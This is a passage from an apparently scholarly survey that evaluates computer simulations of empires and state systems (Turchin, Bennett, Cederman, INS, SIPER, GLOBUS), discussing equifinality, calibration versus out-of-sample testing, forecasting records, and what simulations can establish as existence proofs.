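It could be anything from 0.25 to almost 1. The models might produce nearly the same map, or they might be accurate in rather different places, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

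Equifinality matters mainly for forecasting, because a forecast applies a model to new conditions, where models that agreed about the past may disagree. In the invented worlds of splitting and absorbing states, for example, the three versions gave the same answer when splitting was rare and very different answers when it was common. Someone who had seen only a world where splitting was rare could not tell which rules it followed, or what would happen if a new technology made splitting common.

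Imperial density also doesn't measure hegemony. Every square in a region has a density of 100% whether one empire holds the whole region for 1,000 years or four equal empires share it for that time. A model could therefore get a perfect score while being wrong about whether power was concentrated or divided.

### Checking Turchin's model against other data

Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rewrote Turchin's model from scratch and tested it on facts that the original study had not used. They needed the original code as well as the published description. Two of the parameter values they used differed from the published ones, and military technology turned out to spread only when one square tried to attack another. The original program also measured sea routes as straight lines, so squares on the Caspian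 Sea could in principle attack the Persian Gulf by sea. The new version still produced maps very similar to the original's, and its fit was as good or better.

They then changed only the rule for choosing targets. In the original, polities choose at random, which is unrealistic. In the new "greedy" version, the weaker a neighbour is, the more likely a polity is to attack it, much as the states in Bremer and Mihalka's simulation look for weak targets. The table gives R² for imperial density in each period.

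| Period | Turchin and colleagues | Madge and colleagues, random attacks | Madge and colleagues, greedy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 500 BCE–500 CE | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 500–1500 CE | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

Greedy polities grew so easily that large states soon covered all the available land, including parts of Africa that had few large states in reality. The steppe no longer mattered much, and the results hardly changed when the researchers gave military technology to random squares instead.

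A more realistic rule for choosing targets made the model fit history much worse. One possible reason is that something missing from the model, such as alliances or the difficulty of judging a neighbour's strength, stops real states from conquering weak neighbours one by one, and random attacks happen to have a similar effect. Another is that Turchin and colleagues chose their parameters partly by searching for the best fit to the historical data with random attacks. Madge and colleagues do not report repeating this search for the greedy version, which might have fit better with other values. In either case, the original model's good fit does not show that states choose their enemies at random.

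The new tests used data on the territories of historical polities, the populations of cities and the locations of battles. The model did best on cities. The longer a square had spent inside large simulated states, the more people tended to live in its cities, with R² above 0.5 in each period and as high as 0.75 for 1400–1500. But both maps were quite smooth, because the researchers spread each city's population over the surrounding few hundred kilometres and averaged the simulation over many runs. Fertile land could also produce part of this correlation by itself, since it attracts cities and, in the model, only farmland can belong to a state.

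The model did worse on battles. Across the whole map, simulated attacks matched historical battles poorly because the model produced many attacks in regions without large states, especially sub-Saharan Africa, where the records list few battles. The fit was better within Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, with R² mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. Limiting the comparison to these regions is reasonable because their records are better, but it also excludes the places where the model did worst.

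The model's failure to reproduce individual polities is more serious. Typical simulations of the years 100 and 300 CE had many tiny polities and few large ones within the borders of the Roman empire, and the researchers stopped trying to match the shapes of particular empires. They traced the problem to the rule for collapse, which gives every polity at least a 5% chance of disintegrating in each two-year step. Even without conquest, at most 8% of polities would last a century under that rule, and at most about 1 in 28,000 would last four centuries.

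But the average of 20 such runs resembled the historical map. Large states kept forming and falling apart in roughly the right places, so those places had a high imperial density over a long period. A model can therefore be right about where empires tend to arise even if no single run looks like the world at any particular time. Single runs matter more than the average when the question is how many powers will coexist.

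### Adding the nomads

Bennett's 2022 model combines overcrowding among warriors with pressure from the steppe. Every farming state follows the same rules, with constants that Bennett set in advance. Warriors can use 5% of what the land supports. A state annexes a region if it can bring 20% more warriors there than the current owner can. The winner then loses 10% of the warriors it sent, and the loser loses 80%. When the warriors in any region reach 85% of the number that region can support, the state splits in two.

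States differ in location, history and military efficiency. Military efficiency determines how many warriors a state can supply far from its centre. Nomads with horses can threaten states near the steppe. A threatened state becomes more efficient and can grow larger, and its neighbours then have to catch up. Once the states within a nomadic tribe's reach have more than about 6 million people, the tribes form a confederation that can strike further.

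The program also takes dated events as input. The first states appear on the Nile and in the Fertile Crescent in 1500 BCE, and on the Yellow River in 1200 BCE. Nomads near the Black and Caspian Seas start fighting on horseback in 1000 BCE, and the practice takes 500 years to cross the steppe. Camels make desert transport efficient from 900 BCE. Farming becomes possible in southern China around 200 BCE and later in north-eastern Europe, and in 1000 CE the land held by states becomes twice as productive.

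With all this in place, the average of 32 runs accounted for 73% of the variation in imperial density over the 3,000 years. The model also roughly reproduced the total area under large states, the number of states that lasted at least 50 years, and the sudden growth of the largest states around 600 BCE, which both earlier models had missed.

Several of these successes were partly built into the model. Bennett chose the threshold of 6 million people because it gave the right dates for the first confederation, that of the Scythians, and for the Persian empire that followed, so those dates are not evidence for the model. The match with population is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bennett had earlier found that estimates of past populations made sense if land under a state supported three times as many people as other farmland, and then used that ratio in the model. Once the simulated states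 covered about the right area, the simulated population was bound to be roughly right.

However, the model did not produce the historical states of sub-Saharan Africa or Indonesia. After 500 CE, it also filled Europe and South Asia with a few very large states, so that both came to resemble East Asia, whereas the real Europe had many smaller competing states. The most successful of these models therefore did not reproduce the clearest example of lasting multipolarity in the record. Bennett acknowledged this and wrote that the model needs other behaviours that differ between regions.

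In the model, 30 per cent of states broke up from within and their neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals able to conquer them, and all of them broke up from within. Without the rule that splits an overcrowded state, many of these empires might have lasted much longer, so any conclusion about permanent hegemony drawn from the model depends on a rule about domestic politics.

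### One curve with several explanations

Equifinality is even easier to see with the sizes of wars, because a model has to match only a single curve. In Cederman's sandpile-like model, technological change slowly alters which states can profitably attack their neighbours, until one war sets off others. The sizes of the simulated wars followed a power law much like that of real wars.

Pepinsky offered another possible explanation, in which leaders decide whether to fight, and readily enter small wars but become less willing to continue as a war grows. He wrote that if their willingness follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat thicker tails than the normal one, the same pattern of war sizes results.

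Pepinsky gave no equations, but the story does work if the logistic distribution applies to the logarithm of war size. Suppose that a war ends when it exceeds what a leader will tolerate, that s₀ is the size half of all leaders would tolerate, and that a measures how alike the leaders are. Then:

P(S > s) = 1 / (1 + (s/s₀)^a)

For wars much larger than s₀, this is almost exactly (s/s₀)^(−a), which is a power law. Setting a to 0.41 gives Cederman's slope. No state in this story conquers another, no technology changes and no war spreads. (If the logistic distribution applies to war size itself, very large wars become far too rare and the story fails.)

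Pepinsky did not believe this story, whose assumptions the survey calls "wildly inaccurate", and asked why a simulation with equally false assumptions should get more credit. Cederman had already accepted part of the point, writing that a power law does not guarantee that a sandpile-like process produced it, and that an explanation depends on whether its mechanisms are plausible. Models of forest fires give similar slopes, but Cederman rejected them as an explanation of war because forests and states are too different.

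Cederman's explanation has better support than Pepinsky's, since states do conquer each other and wars do spread to neighbouring countries. That support comes from historical and political research, and the matching curve adds little to it. If wars grow large by spreading from state to state, isolating a conflict early should prevent some of the worst ones, but who the leaders are matters more if wars grow large because some leaders tolerate enormous losses.

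### When the data have already been used

*National Power as Network Flow* shows unusually clearly how fitting a model differs from testing it. Poulshock (2022) measures the power of 193 countries by their national wealth. In the model, trade strengthens both partners, fighting weakens its victims, and power that a country keeps to itself grows slowly.

Poulshock estimated the model's three main parameters from data for 1995 to 2020. Power directed to another country through trade is multiplied by 1.392, and power kept at home grows by 2.5% a year. Each unit of power used for destruction removes about 30 units from the victim, a figure based on a rough comparison of military spending and lost wealth in civil wars.

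Poulshock then ran the model over the same years and compared the results with actual national wealth. The simulations followed the general trends and showed dips in countries at war. Poulshock acknowledged that such backtests do not strictly validate the model, because they rely on the data that determined its parameters. The model also received the real trade and military figures for each year, so it had to predict only how these would affect wealth. Its equations make war reduce wealth, so the simulations were certain to show dips in countries at war.

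The paper then projects an increasingly unipolar world dominated by China, assuming that every country keeps its 2020 trade and military relations. The backtests give little reason to trust this projection. They used trade that changed from year to year, so even a perfect backtest would not have tested the assumption of fixed trade, which the projection depends on most.

### Matching several patterns at once

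Modellers can reduce the problem of equifinality by testing a model against several patterns at once. Many mechanisms can produce one pattern, but fewer can produce several different patterns together. The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues made this argument in 2005 and called the approach pattern-oriented modelling. Even weak patterns can rule out most candidate models if each model has to match all of them with the same rules and parameters.

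Suppose a wrong model has a 1 in 5 chance of matching any one pattern. If the patterns are independent, it has a 1 in 625 chance of matching four. A model that matches all four is impressive if it was one of 10 tried, but someone who has tried 10,000 should expect about 16 wrong models to do the same. A search through parameter values can easily involve that many models.

Bennett's experiments show how a second pattern can expose a mistake that the first would hide. When Bennett delayed the use of camels by 300 years, to 600 BCE, the first confederation near the Black Sea appeared too late. Lowering the threshold from 6 million people to 4 million corrected this, so a modeller who looked only at the west would have accepted the late date for camels. But with the lower threshold, a confederation often formed in East Asia as soon as horse warfare arrived there, about 300 years too early.

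In another experiment, Bennett replaced the nomads with a rule under which all states gradually became more efficient as the world's population grew. Fairly large states filled the map, but none became very large, because all had improved equally. This result counts against shared gains in efficiency as an alternative to nomads, at least with the other constants, some of which Bennett had chosen for a model with nomads.

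Such successes are stronger evidence when the patterns are more independent of each other. In Bennett's model, area and population are nearly the same pattern because one largely determines the other. The contrast between Europe and East Asia is a more independent test, and the model failed it. Some of the patterns can also be produced by more than one mechanism. Bennett wrote that the dated events were necessary to account for the historical record, but the experiments show only that this model needs them. Another model might reproduce the record without them.

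### What an out-of-sample test would need

In an out-of-sample test, researchers check a model against data they did not use to build or calibrate it. They must fix the rules and parameters first and accept the result without adjusting anything. This is difficult with history because modellers already know how it turned out. A modeller who has never used a dataset on Rome still knows that Rome built an empire, and may choose rules that allow one to form.

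Testing a model on a part of the map held back from calibration can help show whether it is right, if that part is large enough. Imperial density gives researchers thousands of squares to compare, but the squares are not independent. An empire of 3 million square kilometres, about the size of Rome's, covers 300 of them. If a modeller calibrates on half of the squares and tests on the other half, the model will probably pass, because nearly every square in the second half has neighbours in the first. A better test would be to calibrate the model on East Asia alone and then predict Europe, or to calibrate it on Eurasia and predict the Americas before Columbus.

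A model should also predict the historical record better than a simpler method does. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) used statistics to test rival explanations of where large societies arose. Two of the predictors were how long people had farmed in a place and how far it was from the steppe. If a formula using only these two facts predicts where large societies arose as well as a simulation of wars and institutions does, the simulation's match with the map gives no reason to believe that wars and institutions worked the way it assumes.

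A test of forecasting ability must also exclude information that nobody would have had at the time. Bennett's program had horse warfare begin near the Black Sea in 1000 BCE, which nobody could have known in 1500 BCE. Bennett also tried letting the nomads invent it once 3 million people lived within their reach. That threshold was the number of people who lived there in 1000 BCE in the runs with the fixed date, so the result, an invention around 1100 BCE, was not an independent prediction. Anyone forecasting a new rivalry lacks such dates, and the outcome may depend mostly on inventions that have not happened yet.

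Such tests are uncommon. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that researchers have applied the theory behind Bennett's civil wars more often than they have tested it. Kaufman and colleagues came closer to the ideal, although they tested a verbal theory, the balance of power, instead of a simulation. Scholars had developed that theory from modern European history, which therefore could not confirm that it holds elsewhere. When Kaufman and colleagues tested it on ancient and non-European systems, it did badly.

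Modellers could test a simulation of hegemony in the same way if they fixed in advance what would count as hegemony and how often they expected it. Even then, history offers few cases. Suppose one model gives any system of states an 80% chance of ending in hegemony, while a rival model gives it 50%. Six hegemonies in eight independent systems would be only 2.7 times as probable under the first model as under the second. The real cases are also not fully independent, since Persia took over much of Assyria's former territory and then fought the Greeks, whom Rome later conquered.

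## Why did international relations turn away from these simulations?

Scholars of international relations were checking simulations against history in the early 1960s, half a century before Turchin and Bennett simulated the empires of Africa, Europe and Asia. For almost 30 years they built ever larger models of world politics, some of them with military funding. Most of the field then moved on to other methods. That shift is evidence against simulation if scholars left because it gave wrong answers, but not if they left because it was expensive or hard to publish.

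### From a diplomatic game to SIPER

In 1959, Oliver Benson of the University of Oklahoma wrote the "Simple Diplomatic Game", one of the first models of world politics to run entirely on a computer. The computer's memory held about 2,000 characters. Nine major powers could act against nine smaller countries but not directly against each other, because Benson assumed that trouble between major powers usually starts with a dispute over a smaller country.

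In *A Reconstruction of Oliver Benson's "Simple Diplomatic Game"*, Krend (1970) rebuilt the program with 25 states and let any of them act against any other. Each state has a "war potential", its share of the world's power, calculated from population, steel output and seven other measures. The user chooses which state acts, against whom, and how strongly, on a scale from 1 (diplomatic protest) to 9 (all-out war). The program then multiplies the acting state's war potential by the strength of the action and by an index of that state's interest in the target.

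In one of Krend's runs, the United States broke off relations with the Soviet Union, which is level 3 on the scale and counts as 30% of full effort. It had 16.1% of the world's war potential and an interest of only 10% in the Soviet Union, since the index depends on things like trade, distance and military bases. Its initial gain was therefore:

0.161 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0048

That is about half a percentage point of world power. But the other states then reacted, and the program subtracted a penalty for acting at a distance, which left the United States 1.3 points worse off than before.

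The loss depended on one constant in the formula for that cost. With Benson's published value, the state that acted always gained. Krend had to double the constant before a powerful state could lose, and the run described here used triple the published value. The weights in the index of war potential also came from intuition. Weighting population heavily made China the world's strongest state, while weighting transport or national income heavily made the United States about twice as strong as any rival.

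Benson's program tracked polarity, labelling the world a balance of power if the two largest coalitions held less than 75% of all war potential and "tight bipolar" if they held at least 90%. Benson reported that the label seldom changed, and that when it did, power had usually become more concentrated. Krend saw the same tendency but thought it might have come only from users repeatedly choosing a coalition leader to act, or from formulas that gave strong states larger gains. The program also never let a state's share fall below 0.1%, so full consolidation was impossible.

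In the Inter-Nation Simulation (INS), which Harold Guetzkow began developing in 1957 with support from the US military, people made the decisions instead. *Endogenizing Politics* (2024), a history of a model that grew out of this work, describes a typical game. Five imaginary nations each had one player in charge of domestic policy and another in charge of foreign policy. The players read a shared "World Newspaper", negotiated through written messages, and had to keep their populations satisfied enough to stay in office.

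Stuart Bremer, who later built the world of hexagons with Mihalka, replaced the human players in INS with a computer program's rules. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, called the program SIPER, for Simulated International Processer, and hoped to make INS into a complete theory of international politics. He argued that a computer model costs more to develop than a game with human players but less to run, and that a researcher can quickly see what difference a change in the rules makes.

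### GLOBUS

SIPER became the starting point for a much larger model. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had used a computer model called WORLD3 to warn of global collapse, and critics complained that WORLD3 left out politics. The political scientist Karl Deutsch wanted a world model that included it, and brought Bremer to the Science Center in West Berlin to lead the work. About 40 people contributed over some eight years. Their model, GLOBUS, had 40,000 variables and parameters and 8,000 equations, compared with about 150 equations in WORLD3. (Cusack and Stoll's *Exploring Realpolitik* came out of the same centre.)

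GLOBUS contained 25 countries, with about three quarters of the world's population and 85% of its military spending. A 26th unit, "Rest of World", accounted for the remaining trade and other flows. Each country had modules for its economy, population, budget, trade, domestic politics and foreign policy. The researchers used databases in which coders had turned newspaper reports into numbers, with each event scored up to 102 points for intensity. A strong expression of hostility was worth about 15 points, and the bombing of civilian areas was among the highest-scoring events.

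*Endogenizing Politics* gives the equation for the hostility H that country x directs at country y:

change in H(x→y) = a × (c + r × H(y→x) − H(x→y))

Here c is the hostility x would show without provocation, r is how strongly x responds to hostility from y, and a is how fast x's bureaucracy adjusts. For American hostility towards the Soviet Union, c was 187.6 and r was 0.21. Suppose Soviet hostility holds steady at 500 points. American hostility then settles at 187.6 + 0.21 × 500, or about 293. If Soviet hostility doubles to 1,000, the American level rises to about 398, an increase of only 36%.

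These numbers rule out some outcomes in advance. With this equation alone, hostility between the two countries can grow without limit only if the product of the two response strengths is at least 1. For that to happen, the Soviet Union would have to answer each extra point of American hostility with almost five of its own. GLOBUS could show a world becoming more hostile or better armed, but the same 25 countries always remained.

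The GLOBUS team tried hard to find users. It presented results to the United Nations and at the Pentagon, and in 1985 a Social Democrat cited the model in the West German parliament to argue against protectionism. *Endogenizing Politics* describes that speech as one of the rare occasions when a politician used the model's results in an argument. The team also made a version for personal computers, which had about 100 registered users in August 1992, mostly students and lecturers.

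### Has simulation really declined?

People were already talking about the decline of global modelling before the Berlin team built GLOBUS. In a 1979 conference talk, Bremer addressed those who felt that "global modeling is dead, or at least fading fast", and told them it was doing well in Berlin. The same year, the director of the institute near Vienna where modellers met each year said he was gratified that nobody had proposed building another global model there.

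The field still looked healthy by some measures in the 1980s. Guetzkow (1987), in *Development and Utilization of Global/World Models in International Affairs*, reported almost 30 wide-ranging models and expected them to have great potential for policy over the next 25 years. However, many of these modeled economies and resources, with little or no politics. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, had been just as hopeful, and offered to bet that by 2000 scholars would commonly acknowledge a great debt to INS.

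Thorson would probably have lost the bet. *Computational International Relations* (2019), an introduction to computing for students of the subject, defines the field as the use of tools such as data mining, automated text analysis, web scraping and machine learning, and does not list simulation. This is only one paper's definition, but the omission is telling because the first generation used computers mostly for simulation.

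Agent-based modelling in general has done better, and it attracted new interest in the 1990s, when cheap computers let one researcher do what had once taken a team. In Robert Axelrod's 1995 tribute model, ten actors in a ring demand payments from their neighbours and fight those who refuse. Some actors come to act together as groups, although no rule creates these groups. Cederman's grid of predators followed in 1997. In 2014, de Marchi and Page described the uptake of agent-based models in political science as "steady and growing".

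Researchers now mostly use these models to study things other than competition between states. *Computational Conflict Research*, a 2020 book, covers agent-based modelling along with text mining and network analysis, and its cases include street protests in Iran, violence against civilians in Congo, and food riots. Cederman has kept using computers to study conflict, as in a 2023 article with Luc Girardin, but he spent many of the years before it studying ethnic civil wars with data on real groups.

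Simulations of whole state systems also continued, though the people working on them often came from other fields. Turchin trained as a biologist, Levine and Modica are economists, and computer scientists rewrote Cederman's program. Political scientists wrote *Fortune Favours the Bold*, so international relations did not abandon the work entirely. State-system simulation may have become a minor specialty that international relations shares with several other disciplines. The evidence for this is indirect, and a count of published simulations by year and subject could change that conclusion.

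### Which reasons count against the models?

In a 1987 paper, Guetzkow, who had spent 30 years promoting simulation, warned that a modeller "can secure outcomes as desired" by choosing the assumptions, parameters and starting conditions. This is one of the strongest reasons for doubt because, unlike expense or academic fashion, it bears directly on whether a model's results are true. Guetzkow's example was WORLD3, whose best-known runs ended in collapse. Bremer had changed its parameters for technological innovation and turned it from a model of "doom" into one of "bloom". Pepinsky made much the same complaint about parameters 18 years later, so agent-based models had not solved the problem.

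Thorson raised a problem that gets worse as models grow. INS and its relatives used very broad quantities, such as a nation's overall capability. Thorson had found with another world model that once such a simulation exists, it is too late to break those quantities down into things researchers can measure separately. People then experiment on the model and compare only its general behaviour with the world's. The large models were supposed to combine many small theories, but combining them made it hard to find out which ones were wrong.

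Cost is a much weaker reason to doubt the results, since an expensive model can be just as accurate as a cheap one. Guetzkow wrote that global models placed "overwhelming" demands on scholarly resources, and GLOBUS shows why, but small models were never so expensive. Krend spent less than $1,000 on computer time to rebuild Benson's game, nearly half of it on testing and tuning. The 8,100 runs in *Fortune Favours the Bold* would have been impractical on Benson's machine. Expense may explain why nobody in international relations was eager to build another GLOBUS, but it can't explain why so few scholars in the field run small models of state systems today.

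Simulations are also hard for other scholars to check. Krend noted in 1970 that neither Benson's original program nor TEMPER, a large simulation of the Cold War, was available to interested researchers. Even a careful written description may not be enough to reproduce a program, as Madge and colleagues found with Turchin's model, and a journal's referees can't be expected to rewrite a program before deciding whether to accept an article. This counts somewhat against older results, because errors in a program that nobody else has run may have gone unnoticed. But the problem can be fixed, and modellers such as Brizhinev now publish their code.

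Changes in what political science rewards probably mattered too. Since 2000, its leading general journals have moved towards research designs that isolate a single cause, studies of individuals and small groups instead of whole societies, and comparisons at one point in time. Researchers can compare towns that received a policy with similar towns that didn't, but they don't have dozens of similar worlds in which to test the effect of a dominant power. Questions about state systems are therefore hard to study to this standard by any method, so their absence from the journals isn't evidence that the simulations gave wrong answers.

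Forecasters had a similar difficulty. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation* (2013), a blog post by people who worked on a US forecasting project, says that articles about political prediction face special hurdles to publication. If that is right, journals discouraged the kind of work that could have shown whether a simulation was any good.

Academic careers shifted toward work with data. For most of the GLOBUS staff, the project was a first academic job that led to a university career. Bremer went on to direct the Correlates of War Project, which compiles data on past wars. But Barry Hughes, another member of the team, continued to work on simulation after leaving Berlin. He developed International Futures, a similar global model that is still in use.

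World events also changed what people wanted to know. After the Cold War, most wars were civil wars, and governments wanted warnings about particular countries. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in 1992 that the main approaches to international relations had all failed to foresee how the Cold War would end. This was a fair criticism of the large simulations, but it also applied to the other approaches, so it doesn't explain why scholars gave up simulation in particular.

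The strongest reasons to doubt the models are therefore the freedom to choose parameters and the lack of convincing tests. Researchers in the field knew about both problems well before it lost interest. The other reasons mainly explain why so few researchers kept working on the models.

### The forecasting record

The most famous test of INS was an attempt to replay the crisis of 1914. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two runs held at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961. Students played leaders from five powers, with the names and events disguised. The researchers gave them a version of the diplomatic history and matched players to leaders by personality as closely as they could. They also chose the leaders carefully, picking Philippe Berthelot for France because he was running the foreign ministry in July 1914 while the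 president and premier were away in Russia.

The disguise was not perfect, as many players said afterwards that the situation resembled the First World War. A messenger seems to have suggested the parallel to several of them near the end of one run. A player who recognises 1914 may act on knowledge of how it turned out. Hermann and Hermann described the runs as a pilot study of how to evaluate simulations, and cautioned that it was not a direct validation of INS.

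Thorson found a deeper problem with any attempt to replay a single event. Suppose the true probability that the 1914 crisis would lead to war was 0.3. A simulation that produced war every time would be wrong, even though it always matched what happened. A correct simulation, run twice, would produce war both times only 9% of the time and neither time 49% of the time. Two wars in two runs would therefore be about 11 times as probable under the wrong simulation as under the correct one. Thorson concluded that reproducing an event is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid simulation, and that nobody had validated INS well enough for policymakers to rely on it heavily.

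Bremer avoided this problem by testing SIPER on general relationships instead of a single event. The program generated 24 systems of five nations each. Bremer then examined how three attributes of nations were related to 14 kinds of behaviour, and compared the results with data on real countries. SIPER matched the real data on about two thirds of these relationships, and INS on just under half. If a match means only that both relationships are positive or both are negative, guessing would be right about half the time, so SIPER did somewhat better than chance and INS did not.

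SIPER's worlds most closely resembled the European state system of the early nineteenth century, which had several great powers. This resemblance is weak evidence about multipolarity because Bremer had put five nations into every system at the start. The comparison with history also depended on how much time a step represented. If a step was a year, the simulated nations changed much faster than Western countries had in recent years. Treating a step as a decade gave a better match, but Bremer arrived at that interpretation by comparing the output with the data.

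GLOBUS, the largest political simulation of its time, covered the years 1970 to 2010, so anyone could later have checked its projections. In 1984, someone suggested using it to simulate German reunification. Bremer's group declined because the subject was politically explosive and because the model could not represent structural changes. Three of the model's 25 countries then ceased to exist: East Germany in 1990, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Czechoslovakia at the end of 1992. Because of its fixed structure, GLOBUS could not have forecast the end of the bipolar world, whatever parameters its builders had chosen.

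Later forecasters had more success by asking narrower questions. In 2007, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, or ICEWS. Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* describes a system that combines statistical and agent-based models to forecast crises in and between countries. Ward and colleagues (2012), who worked on the project, called its forecasts "highly accurate and timely". When a magazine criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring, Predictive Heuristics pointed out that the project had covered only Asia at the time.

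This is some evidence that agent-based models can contribute to useful forecasts. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because a combined system can do well even when one of its parts adds nothing. To find out, researchers would have to compare the system's accuracy with and without the agent-based models. The questions were also much easier to test than questions about hegemony. Forecasters who make monthly forecasts for 30 countries over five years can check 1,800 forecasts, while a single forecast about hegemony might take centuries to check.

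Masad's doctoral dissertation, *Agents in Conflict*, came closer to testing the rules that state-system simulations use. Masad gave the simulated states in two established models of international crises several ways of making decisions, ran the models from historical data, and compared the results with what happened. In one model, states that did not calculate rationally matched events about as well as states that did. In the other, a version based on Thomas Schelling's ideas about coercion did better than the original. Researchers could use this method to choose more realistic rules for a larger simulation. But Masad tested how states behave in a crisis, and a modeller could get that right and still be wrong about how many states survive.

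The boldest forecasts of consolidation were made without simulations. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BCE. In 1978, he extrapolated the long decline in their number and forecast a single world state around 2300.

The date depends heavily on the curve. If the number of units had fallen at a constant percentage rate from 600,000 to today's 195 or so, it would have halved about every 260 years. Getting from 195 to one would take seven to eight more halvings, which puts the world state around the year 4000. Someone who started in 1945 would not predict a world state, because the United Nations had 51 members then and has 193 now. Nobody will be able to check either date for centuries, and the choice between the curves depends on whether whatever drove past consolidation still operates.

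None of the state-system simulations described so far has a tested record of forecasting whether several powers will persist or one will dominate. Benson's and Bremer's programs were not built for that question, GLOBUS could not represent a state disappearing, and the later grid models made no dated predictions about real powers. Bennett's reconstruction of Old World history comes closest to a test, and it failed to reproduce Europe's lasting division.

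## What can a simulation establish by example?

A simulation can provide an existence proof even if it has never forecast anything. If a theorist claims that certain conditions rule out an outcome, one run that meets those conditions and produces the outcome refutes the claim.

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines in detail one of the best-known examples, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling asked readers to place dimes and pennies, representing people from two groups, on an eight-by-eight board and leave some squares empty. A coin is content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and a discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. The board soon separates into blocks of dimes and blocks of pennies, although the rule doesn't require them. Schelling's board showed that sharp racial segregation like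 that in American cities could arise without official policy and from preferences much milder than strong prejudice. A common view had been that one or the other was necessary.

Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, because it describes how something could happen without showing that it did happen that way. Policy and prejudice may still have segregated American cities. Schelling claimed only that some conclusions introduced with "It stands to reason that" don't follow, even if they happen to be true.

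### "Can", "usually" and "will"

One run shows that an outcome can occur under the program's rules, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the outcome occurs. If the outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance in each run, a researcher who runs the program 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and could then publish that run alone. To show that the outcome usually occurs in the program, the researcher has to report all the runs.

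Simulations are much worse at showing that something cannot happen. *Fortune Favours the Bold* reports 8,100 runs. An outcome with a 1 in 2,700 chance in each run would still have a 5% chance of never appearing in that many. A claim that something will happen, or never will, needs a proof about the rules, such as the earlier argument that if states merge but never split, only one will survive unless fighting dies out.

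A simulation run counts against a theory only if it satisfies the theory's assumptions. A realist who was thinking only of a few great powers can therefore set aside Cederman's grid of 400 small states. Theorists seldom list all their assumptions, so they can often answer a counterexample by adding another assumption. The counterexample is still useful to everyone else, because they can now see what the theory depends on.

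### Collective security among hexagons

The weakness of collective security is that every member would rather leave the fight against an aggressor to others, and those that fight end up weaker than those that don't. Critics have argued that collective security therefore fails unless nearly every state takes part.

Cusack and Stoll studied this question in 1994 with a simulation like the one in *Exploring Realpolitik*. Some states practised collective security, while others pursued power aggressively. Cusack and Stoll found that a world of many independent states survived better when some of them practised collective security than when every state looked after only itself.

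An invented calculation shows why partial cooperation can be enough. Let a be the aggressor's share of all the power in the world, and let p be the share of the remaining power that belongs to members of the collective-security system. If the stronger side always wins and non-members stay out, the members can stop the aggressor when:

p(1 − a) > a, or p > a/(1 − a)

If an aggressor has 10% of the world's power, members who hold just over 11% of the rest can stop it. If it has grown to 25%, they need a third of the rest, and at 40% they need two thirds. A small group of members can therefore protect everyone if it acts while aggressors are still small.

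The result depends on what the other states do. If all the non-members join the aggressor, the members need more than half of the world's power. Against an aggressor with 10%, they would then need 56% of the rest instead of 11%.

Losses in war also matter. Members with 30% of the remaining power can stop an aggressor with up to 23% of the world's power. If they fight five wars and lose a tenth of their strength in each, while non-members lose nothing, that limit falls to about 17%.

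Cusack and Stoll's finding refutes the claim that collective security cannot help unless nearly every state takes part. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a partial alliance would protect real states. A simulated state practises collective security only because its rule requires it, but real governments can break their promises. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members of the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Italy completed its conquest the next year.

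### What is the model for?

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. They include explaining something, deciding what data to collect, finding new questions, and testing how well an accepted theory holds up when its assumptions change. A theory can explain events without predicting them. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, for example, but nobody can use it to say when and where the next one will strike.

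Epstein also points out that anyone who imagines how a war would unfold is already using a model, usually one with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. When such a person asks a modeller, "Can you validate your model?", Epstein suggests replying, "Can you validate yours?" The point is fair for AI too, because many confident statements about how AI systems would compete come from unwritten models. But writing a model down only makes it easier to check, not more accurate. A historian's unwritten model may draw on hundreds of cases that a program leaves out.

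Having so many possible purposes also makes it easy to avoid criticism. A modeller whose forecast fails can say that the model was only meant to explain, and if the explanation looks weak, that it was only an illustration. *The Limits to Growth* stated that its graphs were not exact predictions, but it also said that the model could already be of some use to decision-makers, and many readers took the graphs as forecasts. Pepinsky asked people who simulate world politics to be clearer about their purpose. This matters because different uses require different evidence:

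| Use of the model | What the modeller needs to show |
|---|---|
| Illustrate an idea | The outcome occurs at least once, and a reader can follow how |
| Refute a claim that something is impossible | The run meets every condition in that claim |
| Explore what a set of rules does | A general pattern holds across many settings and survives serious attempts to break it |
| Describe a particular case | Evidence supports the features included, and the modeller says what is missing |
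| Explain a real outcome | The mechanism is plausible in that case, and the results match the relevant data without very special settings |
| Forecast | The model has repeatedly predicted data its builders had not seen, and they can say when it works |
| Suggest an analogy | Nothing in advance, but any conclusion needs separate evidence |
| Help a group understand a shared problem | The model represents the participants' own views, including those of the less powerful |

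A model good enough for one of these uses may not be good enough for another. Cusack and Stoll's simulation can refute a claim of impossibility, for example, but using it to explain why a real state system survived would require evidence that the real states acted like the simulated ones.

### Is possibility too cheap?

A programmer can make a simulation produce almost anything. *Agent-Based Modeling* (2005), an online notebook about the method, suggests that it may be just a style of programming for simulations that track individual parts. If so, the method doesn't limit what the rules can be. Someone who wants to show that ten states can coexist forever can write a rule under which no state attacks. The run would be a valid existence proof, but we would learn nothing from it.

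This objection holds for many possible programs, but not equally for all of them. Klein, Marx and Fischbach (2018), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Social Science, History, and Philosophy*, write that a successful simulation explains a pattern by finding conditions sufficient to produce it. They also expect modellers to justify their choices and say what each part of the program represents. Sufficient conditions are easy to find if any will do, but much harder to find if other people must have reason to accept them.

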